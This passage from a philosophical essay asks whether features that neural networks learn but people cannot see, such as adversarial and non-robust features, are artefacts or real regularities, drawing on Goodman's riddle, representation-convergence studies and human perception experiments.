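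It is fair to call someone anthropocentric for rejecting a feature only because people can't see it. The charge doesn't apply to the worry about artefacts, because visible features such as lens flares can be artefacts too. Buckner's 2020 papers already contain a better rule, which is to find out where a feature comes from before deciding what it is evidence for.

### Does a theory of artefacts presuppose an answer to the riddle?

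HLRS's *The strangest error*, an unsigned blog post, argues that nobody can have the theory Buckner wants. It responds to the philosophers Charles Rathkopf and Bert Heinrichs, who discussed "strange errors", classifications so odd that we would question the sanity of a person who made them. They hoped that a theory of artefacts might predict these errors, which could be especially harmful in medicine.

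The post objects that a theory of artefacts would have to predict a network's artefacts without anyone running the network. But only the trained network has learned exactly those patterns, and there is no reason to expect another method to arrive at the same ones. The post claims that a theory that could predict them would amount to a justified general principle of induction. If Goodman's riddle has no solution, there can be no such principle and therefore no theory of artefacts, and whenever engineers eliminate one strange error, another will develop.

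This is a good argument against a complete theory. To list every artefact that a network might learn, someone would need to know which patterns in the data it will generalise from and which of those belong to the world, and that is very close to Goodman's question. But the argument can't also rule out theories of particular artefacts, because people already have some. Before building a network, anyone can work out that patches three pixels wide, placed two pixels apart, will overlap unevenly. Training might compensate for the unevenness, so the prediction isn't certain. A theorem gives the size of the Gibbs overshoot. The theory of lens flare rests on induction, since opticians expect glass to bend light tomorrow as it does today, but they didn't have to solve Goodman's riddle to study lenses.

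A piecemeal theory of this kind doesn't solve Goodman's riddle, because it takes predicates such as "lens" and "filter width" for granted. It also leaves open how many artefacts remain undiscovered. But it can explain to an engineer how a particular pattern arises and when to expect it, which may be enough to use the pattern as evidence. HLRS's *April 14th* announces a talk in which Rathkopf separates whether people can use a network's output as evidence from whether the network itself knows anything. For example, a lens flare can be evidence of where the sun was, though no one thinks the camera knows the sun's position.

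The comparison with lens flare is limited because photographers could put the camera down and look at the scene. Mathematicians who study the Gibbs phenomenon also already know the signal they are approximating. Nobody can look at a bird and check whether the faint pattern is there, so researchers have to compare what different instruments and learning methods find.

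## Do the same features appear when the learning method changes?

Buckner's proposal to triangulate assumes that a pattern that belongs to birds can appear in networks that learn in very different ways, while an artefact of one learning method won't. Theories of projectibility differ on how much this agreement matters. On Boyd's theory, a feature that recurs across methods is more likely to have an underlying mechanism in the world. For Valero, a feature that only one kind of network could detect would be just as legitimate as one that every network found, as long as it remained predictive.

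### Four ways to learn from pictures

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares four learning methods. In supervised learning, the network gets a label for every picture. The other three methods are self-supervised, so the network learns from a task that needs no labels. In contrastive learning, the program makes two altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping it and changing its colours, and trains the network to produce similar outputs for those copies and different outputs for different pictures. In masked image modelling, the network fills in hidden parts of a picture. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise added to a picture. To see what a self-supervised network has learned, researchers then train a one-layer classifier on its outputs with labels.

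The team made robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and of Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They used the filtering method of Ilyas and colleagues, which alters a random photograph to give it the features and label of another. In the robust version, the alterations could be any size, so a person can usually see what the label refers to. In the non-robust version, made with an ordinary filter network, the alterations had a length of at most 0.5, so the pictures still look like the original photographs, which are unrelated to their new labels.

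Li and colleagues trained each method on each version and tested it on ordinary photographs. Because some methods do better than others even on ordinary data, they used a ratio, and took the worst ratio across the four methods *T*:

$$\min_T\ \frac{\text{accuracy of } T \text{ after training on the altered pictures}}{\text{accuracy of } T \text{ after training on ordinary photographs}}$$

| Dataset | Robust features | Non-robust features |
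|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.672 | 0.134 |

On Tiny-ImageNet, the gap was much smaller for supervised learning alone (0.880 against 0.645) than for diffusion (0.861 against 0.141). Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that work within one learning method and aren't "real features".

Something useful carried over despite the low ratios. Contrastive learning's ratio for non-robust features was 0.433, whereas guessing would give about 0.13. The second figure is the 10% accuracy of guessing divided by the 78.5% that a contrastive network reached on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs in another of their experiments.

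### Did the other methods have a reason to learn the patterns?

A picture in the non-robust dataset might look like a truck, contain a faint pattern that an ordinary network associates with cats, and have the label "cat". A supervised network can reduce its loss only by using the pattern, because the truck has no connection with the label. A network trained to fill in missing parts of images gets no label and does best by learning what trucks look like. The robust dataset has no such conflict, because the visible content agrees with the label. So the self-supervised methods may have failed to learn a pattern that was present in the images. A network that restores missing parts of chest X-rays might likewise fail to learn a small tumour that takes up very few pixels, but this would not show that the tumour was an artefact.

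The choice of filter also favoured supervised learning, because a supervised classifier had selected the patterns. Li and colleagues therefore reversed the experiment and took non-robust features from each of the self-supervised networks. In one version they started from random noise instead of photographs, so there was no truck to compete with the pattern. These are the resulting accuracies on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs:

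| Source of the features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive network | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked network | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion network | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Each method did best with its own features. The contrastive row is the strongest evidence of this, because the supervised network had labels and no visible competing features, yet learned little that helped with ordinary photographs. The masked row is less clear, since the contrastive network learned almost as much from the masked method's features as the masked network did.

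The word "robust" is also misleading here. Li and colleagues used AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks than the 2019 paper used, to test networks trained on the robust version of CIFAR-10, with a limit of 4/255 per colour value. The supervised network kept 3.5% accuracy and the contrastive one kept 0.2%. "Robust features" therefore means features taken from a robust network, and the experiment really compares visible alterations with ones too small to see.

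### Attacks that carry over and attacks that don't

The transfer of adversarial examples is a cleaner test, because all the networks train on ordinary photographs. Li and colleagues made adversarial examples for a supervised ResNet-50 and found that they also fooled two supervised networks with quite different designs. The examples transferred poorly to networks trained by the other three methods, even though one of these, the contrastive network, was also a ResNet-50, so changing the training task reduced transfer more than changing the architecture did.

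In their 2019 paper, Ilyas and colleagues explained transfer by saying that separate networks learn similar features from similar data. But the networks they compared also had the same labels and training task, which weakens this argument, because the similar features could come from the task as easily as from the animals in the pictures.

Part of the poor transfer comes from how the researchers constructed the attacks. An attack on the contrastive task lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. Contrastive training uses crops, colour changes and an extra layer. When the researchers left these out of the attack and pushed the network's output as far as possible from its original value, accuracy fell to 33.2%. An attack aimed directly at the labels reduced it to 0.8%. Li and colleagues accept that the distinction between methods isn't absolute.

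The fixed-label result is still good evidence that some non-robust features are projectible for ordinary photographs, but these findings make it less likely that every good learner would find them. Training with labels rewards a network for using anything that separates the classes, including both artefacts of its own processing and real differences too slight for the other methods to keep. Li and colleagues didn't trace the patterns to either source.

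### The Platonic representation hypothesis

By contrast, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made the bolder claim, in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that networks trained for different tasks, on different kinds of data, are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's image of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things.

Their main measure compares neighbours. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision network turns each picture into a list of numbers, its representation of the picture, and a language model does the same for each caption. For every item *i*, the program finds the *k* = 10 nearest items according to each network, $N^A(i)$ and $N^B(i)$, and calculates the average share that the two sets have in common:

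$$\text{overlap}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N^{A}(i)\cap N^{B}(i)|}{k}.$$

Huh and colleagues found that language models which were better at predicting text overlapped more with vision networks. The highest score was 0.16, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated networks. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 is weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on many tasks were also more alike than those that did badly.

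"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of agreement between networks: fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, larger networks can get closer to the best representation, and networks prefer simple solutions. The third cause makes agreement weaker evidence about the world, since two networks may agree partly because they share a preference for functions that are simple for networks.

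Huh and colleagues also proved convergence for an idealised world. In this world every sensor is one-to-one, so that different events always give different readings. The learner has to distinguish pairs of observations made close together in time from pairs picked at random. The best representation for this makes the similarity of *a* and *b* equal, apart from a constant, to their pointwise mutual information,

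$$\text{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

If beaks appear in 1% of all observations but in 50% of those made near a feather, the ratio is 50 and the PMI is about 3.9. A one-to-one sensor only renames the events and leaves these frequencies unchanged, so learners with cameras and those with microphones end up with the same similarities.

But renaming green and blue things as grue and bleen is also one-to-one if each event includes its date, so the proof gives no reason to prefer either of Goodman's vocabularies. It also assumes plenty of data from the whole distribution, which would have to include emeralds from after *t*. It therefore doesn't apply to learners that have seen only earlier emeralds.

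Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real sensors aren't one-to-one either. A caption leaves out most of what is in a photograph, and a photograph can't easily convey a belief in freedom of speech. They add that a system built for a single purpose may do best with shortcuts that have little to do with reality. A network that only sorts birds from empty branches is much closer to that case than to a general-purpose model.

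### How much convergence is there?

Some measures of similarity rise as networks grow, even when the networks have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons. Wider networks produce a longer list of numbers for each item, and with only 1,024 items, long lists can look similar by chance. Deeper networks have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, so a high score by chance becomes more likely.

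To correct for this, they shuffled the captions, recalculated the best match and repeated this many times. They then took a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescaled the real score *s* (on a measure with a maximum of 1) to

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes about 0.17. Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. For centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all items at once, the correlation with language-model ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks become more similar in which items are neighbours but not in the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis, after Plato's student.

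Even the overlap between nearest neighbours may be a coarse measure of similarity. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the closest match for a photograph of a car may be any other car. Among millions, a vision network can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the overlap between a vision network and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection grew to 15 million items. Pairs of networks that worked on the same kind of data still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62. The overlap between pictures and text was stable when the neighbourhood was set to 1% of all items, so that it grew with the collection. More detailed captions increased the overlap, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues concluded that vision and language networks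 share broad categories but organise the details differently.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the disagreement to differences in how strict the similarity measures are. Two networks can give every item the same neighbours, for example, but place them at different distances. Shi, Han and colleagues also show that correcting the best match over all layers can itself remove a trend. In one family of language models, the correction turned a correlation of 0.68 between size and CKA into −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction, so they regard convergence in overall distances as an open question. They attribute the drop that Koepke and colleagues found at least partly to the larger number of items, because an item's ten nearest neighbours among millions cover much shorter distances than its ten nearest among a thousand.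 That is right, but it doesn't explain why similarity fell so much less between networks of the same kind under the same change.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates relations between items from the distances between them. According to Shi and colleagues, it finds convergence in the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. They found that about 88% of the links shared by two networks joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so comparing the trees adds little to measuring neighbour overlap.

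A philosophical criticism would apply even if the convergence were complete. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that agreement between networks doesn't settle what their representations are about, and that they may have converged on a spurious correlation. It connects this with the disjunction problem. If an animal's brain state occurs when it sees a dog, and also when it sees a fox in poor light, the state might represent dogs, with occasional mistakes, or it might correctly represent "dog, or fox in poor light". Grue is a disjunctive predicate, like "dog, or fox in poor light". *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that researchers don't agree on what the networks are supposed to be converging on.

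### Natural abstractions

The AI researcher John Wentworth makes a similar claim about learners in general. According to his natural abstraction hypothesis, relatively few quantities summarise most of what is useful for predicting the physical world, and very different minds will end up using roughly the same ones. His example is a gas, in which collisions between molecules soon wipe out almost all information about where each one started. Any learner trying to predict what the gas will do is then left with little useful information except its energy, its volume and the number of particles.

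The mathematical version concerns a quantity Λ that summarises several parts of the world, $X_1,\dots,X_n$. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions, at least approximately. Once we know Λ, the parts give no further information about each other,

$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n\mid\Lambda)\approx\prod_i P(X_i\mid\Lambda),$$

and any one part is enough to work out Λ. The bias of a bent coin is a natural latent for two long series of tosses. Either series reveals the bias, and someone who knows the bias learns nothing from the first series that would help her predict the second. Wentworth's work includes a proof that when two learners make the same predictions about the parts, each can roughly translate the other's natural latents into her own.

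The proof requires the learners to make the same predictions, so it doesn't cover Goodman's case, where one person expects emeralds to be green after *t* and another expects them to be blue.

But the definition doesn't depend on human perception, and a non-robust feature can satisfy it. If we make the toy picture of 3,072 weak numbers a hundred times larger and cut it in half, adding up the numbers in either half gives the label almost without error. The two halves are also independent once we know the label. The label is therefore a natural latent of the picture, though a person might see only noise. An attacker could still reverse the sum by shifting every number by 0.03.

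Heavy compression is also a natural latent of a photograph, because it leaves marks in every part of the file. So the definition can distinguish a real regularity from an accident, but it doesn't guarantee that compressed files will continue to show dogs.

Critics object that, even for a gas, people have to decide what the parts are and which details to ignore, and that another observer could decide differently. They also doubt that the important concepts are generally natural latents. The mathematics doesn't imply that they are, and the networks that seem to support the idea have mostly learned from photographs and text that people made.

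### Is there one correct set of features?

Two networks could have a perfect overlap score without using the same features. If a network's last layer computes $3f_1+f_2$, and we define $g_1=f_1+f_2$ and $g_2=f_1-f_2$, then the same output is $2g_1+g_2$. We can define either pair in terms of the other, just as we can with green and blue, and grue and bleen. Switching from the $f$ pair to the $g$ pair multiplies every distance between pictures by √2, so each picture keeps the same neighbours.

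The symmetry is only partial inside a real network. Between layers, the network usually applies a simple operation to each number separately, such as replacing negative values with zero. That operation is easier to describe in terms of the original numbers than in terms of their sums and differences. But if a network stores more features than it has numbers, as the work on superposition suggests, the features can't all be single numbers, and researchers need some other way to identify them.

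A popular tool for finding a network's features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's activity as a sum of a few entries from a long list. Researchers choose the list's length. If the pictures show four kinds of bird in three poses, a list of seven entries can have one for each kind and one for each pose, while a list of twelve can have one for every combination of kind and pose. Both lists describe all the pictures. With an unlimited list, every training picture could have its own entry, which would be perfectly accurate but explain nothing. Choosing between these descriptions requires the kind of preference that Goodman's riddle is about.

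A network may also have knowledge that isn't stored as features. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit. For example, a chess program might reliably choose the stronger of two moves by searching ahead, without any part of it representing the fact that the move is stronger.

This problem matters less for deciding whether a pattern recurs than for listing everything a network has learned. Researchers can check whether the same alteration changes two networks' answers, or whether a second network can learn from the alteration, without first finding the correct list of features for either network.

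### When agreement is evidence

Agreement between learning methods is stronger evidence that a pattern is real when their errors are independent. Suppose that each of three methods would find a given pattern half the time if it really belonged to birds, and one time in ten if it didn't. If the methods err independently, all three find a real pattern with probability 1/8 and a spurious one with probability 1/1,000, so their agreement favours the real pattern by 125 to 1. If a shared flaw makes all three err on the same occasions, the probability that they all find a spurious pattern rises to 1/10, and the ratio falls to 1.25 to 1.

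The four methods that Li and colleagues compared all learned from the same photographs, so all four could have learned a mark left by a popular lens. Vision and language networks have less in common, but people took the photographs and wrote the captions, and people tend to photograph and write about the same things. Huh and colleagues mention another source of agreement, researchers' preference for designs that imitate human abilities and suit the available hardware.

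The agreement between vision and language models also does little to show whether a feature people can't see is an artefact, because it is strongest for broad categories they could already see, such as cars. Almost no caption mentions a faint ripple in the pixels, so a language model had little chance to learn about one, and its failure to do so is no evidence that the ripple is an artefact.

A better test would vary the cameras as well as the learning methods, and make faint patterns useful to every method. A pattern that every network learned would then probably come from the birds. Even so, the networks would all share a bias against date-switched features, so they would all predict that emeralds first examined after 2035 will be green, whether or not that is true.

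## Does the standard for a good feature depend on human perception?

Writers on adversarial examples often use "non-robust" to mean "invisible to people". In his preprint, Buckner calls the features non-robust "in the sense that humans for whatever reason cannot recognize them". The definition that Ilyas and colleagues gave refers only to Δ, the set of changes an attacker may make to a picture, and not to human recognition. It also doesn't settle whether a feature is gerrymandered.

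A feature can have any one of these properties without the others:

| Feature | Can tiny pixel changes reverse it? | Can people see it? | Is it gerrymandered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bird's outline | No | Yes | No |
| The sum of 3,072 weak numbers | Yes | No | No |
| The date-switched outline | No | Yes, if they know the date | Yes |
| One black pixel in a white margin | No | No | Depends on what put it there |

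People will overlook a single black pixel in a sharp photograph, but an attacker who can change each colour value by at most 8/255 can't turn that pixel white. The date-switched outline, the only feature in the table that clearly behaves like grue, would pass tests for both visibility and robustness to pixel changes.

### Robust to which changes?

Whether the sum of 3,072 numbers counts as robust depends heavily on Δ. Suppose camera noise moves each number up or down by 0.03, independently and with equal probability. The movements mostly cancel, so the normalised sum typically shifts by only 0.03, and its accuracy falls by about a hundredth of a percentage point. The attacker who reversed the sum also moved each number by 0.03, but always against the label, so the movements added up. The definition considers the most harmful change in Δ, so the sum is non-robust whenever Δ allows changes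 of 0.03 per number, even though the noise has only one chance in 2³⁰⁷² of matching the attacker's shift.

A detector for upright bird outlines could still work after both of these changes but fail if someone turned the picture by 90 degrees. The sum would not change, since turning a square picture only moves the same numbers to new places. So the outline is the only robust one of the two if Δ contains small shifts, but the sum is if Δ contains quarter turns instead.

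Enlarging Δ never makes a feature more robust, because it gives the attacker more changes to choose from. Every useful feature is robust if Δ allows no changes, and no feature is robust if Δ allows the attacker to swap the picture for any other. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) describes experiments in which networks that had learned to withstand one kind of attack still failed against others, including simulated snow and fog. Heavier snow hides more of an object from a person, but didn't always cause the networks to make more mistakes.

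The formula doesn't determine which changes belong in Δ, and researchers usually choose small changes to colour values that people don't notice. Engstrom and colleagues agreed with critics that these are a very small part of the changes a network should withstand, but said their work was about "human-alignment". They wanted to show that networks rely on patterns people can't perceive. The 2019 paper acknowledges, in a passage Boge quotes, that some highly predictive features may be non-robust only "under a human-selected notion of similarity".

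Human perception also enters through the labels. If people labelled the photographs by looking at them, a useful feature is one that predicts what people saw. Researchers normally give an altered picture the same label as the original. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) state in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that this assumes the change was too small to alter the true class. They also point out that an adversarial example only has to cause a mistake. If it had to be imperceptible, or to produce an answer that people would reject, nobody could make one that fooled people.

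### What people perceive in adversarial pictures

People may fail to see a pattern for several reasons. The change to the panda photograph was smaller than one step on the 256-level scale of an ordinary image file, so such a file couldn't store it. Even when researchers magnify the change, people find no meaningful structure in it, according to Elsayed and colleagues. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) suggest that people may miss such changes because of the limits of their eyes, and that this reveals little about the concepts they use to recognise objects. The same sort of limit hides some feather colours from us.

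Elsayed and colleagues tested whether alterations designed to fool networks also affect people. They altered photographs to fool ten networks at once, for example so that the networks would classify a cat as a dog. Some of the networks had an extra first layer that imitated how the human eye blurs images away from the centre of vision. 38 people saw such pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and pressed one of two buttons. The alterations changed colour values by up to 32 of 255 levels, which is enough for people to see, but someone with unlimited time would generally still recognise the cat.

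Any visible disturbance might make a briefly shown picture harder to recognise, so as a control the team also added each alteration to the photograph upside down. The upright alterations fooled two further networks between 57% and 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed their answers on fewer than 1.5% of pictures. Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 29 were less accurate on altered pictures than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate than on flipped ones. For spiders and snakes, the numbers were 19 and 16 out of 24, and for broccoli and cabbage they were 21 and 23 out of 32. Averaged over all trials, the difference between upright and flipped alterations was statistically clear for the pets and vegetables and borderline for the spiders and snakes.

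In a second test, neither of the two options was correct. For example, people might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and choose between "dog" and "cat". In all three groups, they chose the target of the alteration more than half the time, so the alterations did more than make the pictures harder to recognise. The bias was significant when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly. So some features that networks use also influence people, at least when the alterations are large and people have little time to look.

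Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues tested much subtler alterations in 2023, without the brief flash. They showed people two altered versions of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, although neither looked much like one. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no colour value had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255. They typically felt their choices were arbitrary. A pattern can affect people's judgement without standing out to them, so asking people what they notice is a poor way to decide which features only networks can use.

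A limit on the size of a change also doesn't reliably predict what people will notice. In another 2023 study, Guy Gaziv and colleagues altered pictures using standard networks and adversarially trained ones, with the same limit on the length of the change. The alterations made with standard networks hardly affected the categories people reported, while those made with adversarially trained networks often changed them. If Δ is supposed to contain only changes that leave a picture the same to people, a single limit on length can't define it.

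Zhou and Firestone asked people to guess which label a network had given to a strange picture. About 200 people took part in each of their eight experiments, except the last, which had 400. The table gives the share of people who agreed with the network more often than chance would predict, and the share of pictures on which people did so:

| Pictures | Task | People above chance | Pictures above chance |
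|---|---|---|---|
| 48 patterns that a network labelled as objects | Network's label or a random one | 98% | 94% |
| The same | Network's first or second choice | 91% | 71% |
| The same | Network's label among all 48 | 88% | 79% |
| The same | "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90% | 81% |
| 8 patterns like television static | Match a pattern to a label | 81% | 100% |
| 100 altered handwritten digits | Guess the network's wrong answer | 89% | 73% |
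| 22 photographs with noise in a corner | Network's label or a random one | 87% | 100% |
| 106 computer-made objects with altered surfaces | Network's label or a random one | 83% | 78% |

These percentages show how many people and pictures were above chance, but not how far above. In the first experiment, people chose the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is good evidence that the network and the people were responding to some of the same things, such as the crossed red lines in a pattern that the network labelled "baseball". Zhou and Firestone add that a person can judge that a cloud looks like a dog without judging that it is one. The networks had to pick a label and could not make this distinction.

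But most of these pictures contain patterns that people can see. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the altered panda, and Boge objects that the experiments cover only a selected subset of adversarial examples. Zhou and Firestone argued that invisible alterations matter less in practice because slightly rotating or resizing the picture usually removes their effect. Crawford and colleagues' later results count against this as a general claim, since most of their ordinary adversarial examples remained adversarial after small rotations and crops. The guessing experiments therefore don't show whether people can detect many of the patterns that non-robust features respond to at all.

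### Predicting without a human concept

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, until an investigator found that he was responding to cues from people around him. Researchers use his name for networks that rely on shortcuts, such as the hospital cue in the chest X-rays. Boge describes the opposite case, the "Actually Smart Hans Problem", in which a network predicts well because it has found features that hold widely, but researchers can't recognise those features and have no concepts for them. Scientists would then make successful predictions without understanding why they succeed.

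His main examples come from particle physics. Physicists often look for a new particle by calculating its mass from the particles it decays into. In units where the speed of light is 1, the mass is given by

$$m^2=\Big(\sum_i E_i\Big)^2-\Big\lVert\sum_i \mathbf{p}_i\Big\rVert^2,$$

where $E_i$ is the energy of decay product *i* and $\mathbf{p}_i$ is its momentum. Two photons with an energy of 5 each give a mass of 10 if they fly off in opposite directions and a mass of 0 if they fly in the same direction. So neither photon's energy reveals the mass by itself.

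In 2014 Pierre Baldi and colleagues trained a deep network to separate simulated collisions that produced a hypothetical heavy particle from those that didn't. They gave it basic measurements, such as each particle's momentum across the beam. Adding calculated masses and similar quantities improved its performance only a little but helped simpler learning methods much more. The deep network had apparently learned most of this information from the basic measurements. But its advantage over the other methods was smaller in a second test with different simulated particles.

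Spencer Chang and colleagues tested a similar network in 2018 by removing the information about mass. They counted how many simulated collisions fell within each small range of masses, then weighted each collision by the inverse of that count, so a range with 1,000 collisions and a range with 10 would each have a total weight of 1. This flattened the bump that would normally reveal a new particle. For one hypothetical particle, the network was then no better than guessing. For another, the team also had to remove information about the angles at which electrons and positrons flew off to get the same result.

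In *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, Boge and de Regt add an example from astronomy. Raban Iten and colleagues trained a network to predict where the Sun and planets would appear from Earth, and forced it to pass all its information through a very narrow middle layer. The numbers in that layer turned out to correspond to angles in a Sun-centred description.

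Boge hesitates to say that such networks have concepts. The particle-physics network almost certainly had no notion of a particle or of decay, so he calls what it learned a functional concept proxy, meaning something that functions as a concept in some tasks but not in others. He thinks this makes the problem worse, because a system that really had a new concept could probably explain it to us.

In all these cases, however, physicists already knew the quantity the network had found. Chang and colleagues could remove the mass because they knew how to calculate it, and Iten and colleagues knew which angles to compare with the network's numbers. The examples show that networks can arrive at good features without people supplying them, but none of these features is one for which people have no concept. Boge thinks that science may soon have to deal with such features.

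Mass is still a useful example for asking what makes a feature legitimate. Nobody can see the mass of a decayed particle, but it supports predictions because energy and momentum obey known laws. A network that had used it before physicists had the concept would have predicted just as well. The labels didn't come from human perception either, because the simulation specified which collisions contained the particle. The simulation did rely on physicists' assumptions, though, and Boge warns that a network trained on simulations that assume particular masses may miss particles with other masses.

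Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, argues that networks learn both human and non-human concepts. He counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. "Smartphone" became a human concept recently, and a non-robust feature could become one once someone learned to describe it. A network that sorts sweaters from shoes might use the shape that defines them, clues that people also use (such as shoelaces), reliable clues that people don't use (such as a texture typical of sweaters), or accidental patterns in the dataset.

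Freiesleben cites transfer learning as evidence that networks don't learn only accidents. In transfer learning, engineers reuse parts of a trained network for a new task and need little new data, so the features must be useful beyond one dataset. But people usually choose the new tasks too, so this doesn't show whether people use the same features.

His evidence for human concepts comes from a method that compares a network's activity on pictures with and without, say, a basketball. Researchers find the direction in which the activity differs, move the activity along it and see whether the network's answer changes. As Freiesleben notes, if basketballs are the only orange things in the examples, the direction might stand for "orange" instead. This is a small version of Goodman's problem. The method also can't find a concept that nobody has, because researchers must first supply examples of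 it.

Freiesleben's evidence for non-human concepts is adversarial examples and the work of Ilyas and colleagues. Adversarial examples alone would not be enough, since a new network learns nothing useful from some of them, such as Nakkiran's, but the fixed-label experiment does support the conclusion. Freiesleben also speculates that there are probably many more useful concepts that people don't use than ones they do. That may be true, but people may still be able to use the concepts they don't use. For example, they can see the texture of a sweater but may ignore it because the shape is easier to recognise from a distance.

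### When people set the task

People decide what a network should predict and how serious each mistake is. Freiesleben observes that someone might consider mistaking a leopard for a cheetah less serious than mistaking it for an elephant, or might count all errors equally. This choice determines which predictor is best. He also notes that the data determine the best prediction only for inputs that the data source can produce. If no camera would ever produce a particular altered picture, the data don't determine the right answer for it, so somebody has to decide it.

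The best argument that a standard for good features can't avoid human perception is that we sometimes have nothing else to judge a network's label by. Buckner compares adversarial pictures with the photograph of a dress that some people saw as blue and others as gold. People could ask what colour the real dress was, but an artificially generated picture may show no real object to check. If a network labels a pattern of static "robin", there is no actual bird to check the label against, and we call the answer a mistake because the pattern doesn't look like a robin to us. Even with ordinary photographs, what counts as a sweater or a chair depends partly on what people recognise and use as one.

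On the other side, people can choose a question without choosing its answer. People ask which mushrooms are poisonous because of a human interest, and the answer depends on human bodies, but a chemical test can detect the poison whether or not poisonous mushrooms look alike. Whether a photograph shows a panda can likewise depend on which animal stood in front of the camera. Altering the file later doesn't change that, so the altered panda photograph would still be a photograph of a panda even if everyone who saw it said "gibbon". Static wasn't made by photographing an animal, so there is no fact about robins for a feature to predict, and an engineer can leave it out of the test.

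Freiesleben thinks a panda's distinctive shape should overrule a texture that resembles a gibbon's. We can defend this without appealing to what people find striking. If the label refers to the animal that was photographed, shape is a better guide than texture against an attacker who can easily alter texture but not shape.

An engineer can also choose Δ without considering what people notice. She could photograph the same birds with many cameras, in different light and from different angles, and include in Δ the differences she measured. Some of these differences would be obvious to people and others invisible. They would probably show that the sum of 3,072 numbers is not a robust feature. Each number tends to be slightly higher in pictures with the positive label, so slightly dimming one of those pictures has the same effect as the attacker's shift.

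This argument seems stronger, at least for labels that refer to animals, diseases or particles. People still choose the label and the range of conditions according to their interests, but whether a feature predicts that label under those conditions doesn't have to depend on human perception. The argument doesn't solve Goodman's riddle, however, because the engineer still has to rely on other generalisations to judge which conditions matter, much as physicists rely on their laws when they calculate a mass.

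Human perception belongs in the standard when the task is to predict people's responses, such as which photographs they will find beautiful. Freiesleben also suggests that making self-driving cars rely on the features people use may be worthwhile for safety. A person can more easily anticipate that a car will miss a stop sign hidden by snow than that it will respond to a faint ripple in the pixels. This is a good reason to prefer the familiar feature when people have to supervise the network, even if the ripple predicts equally well.
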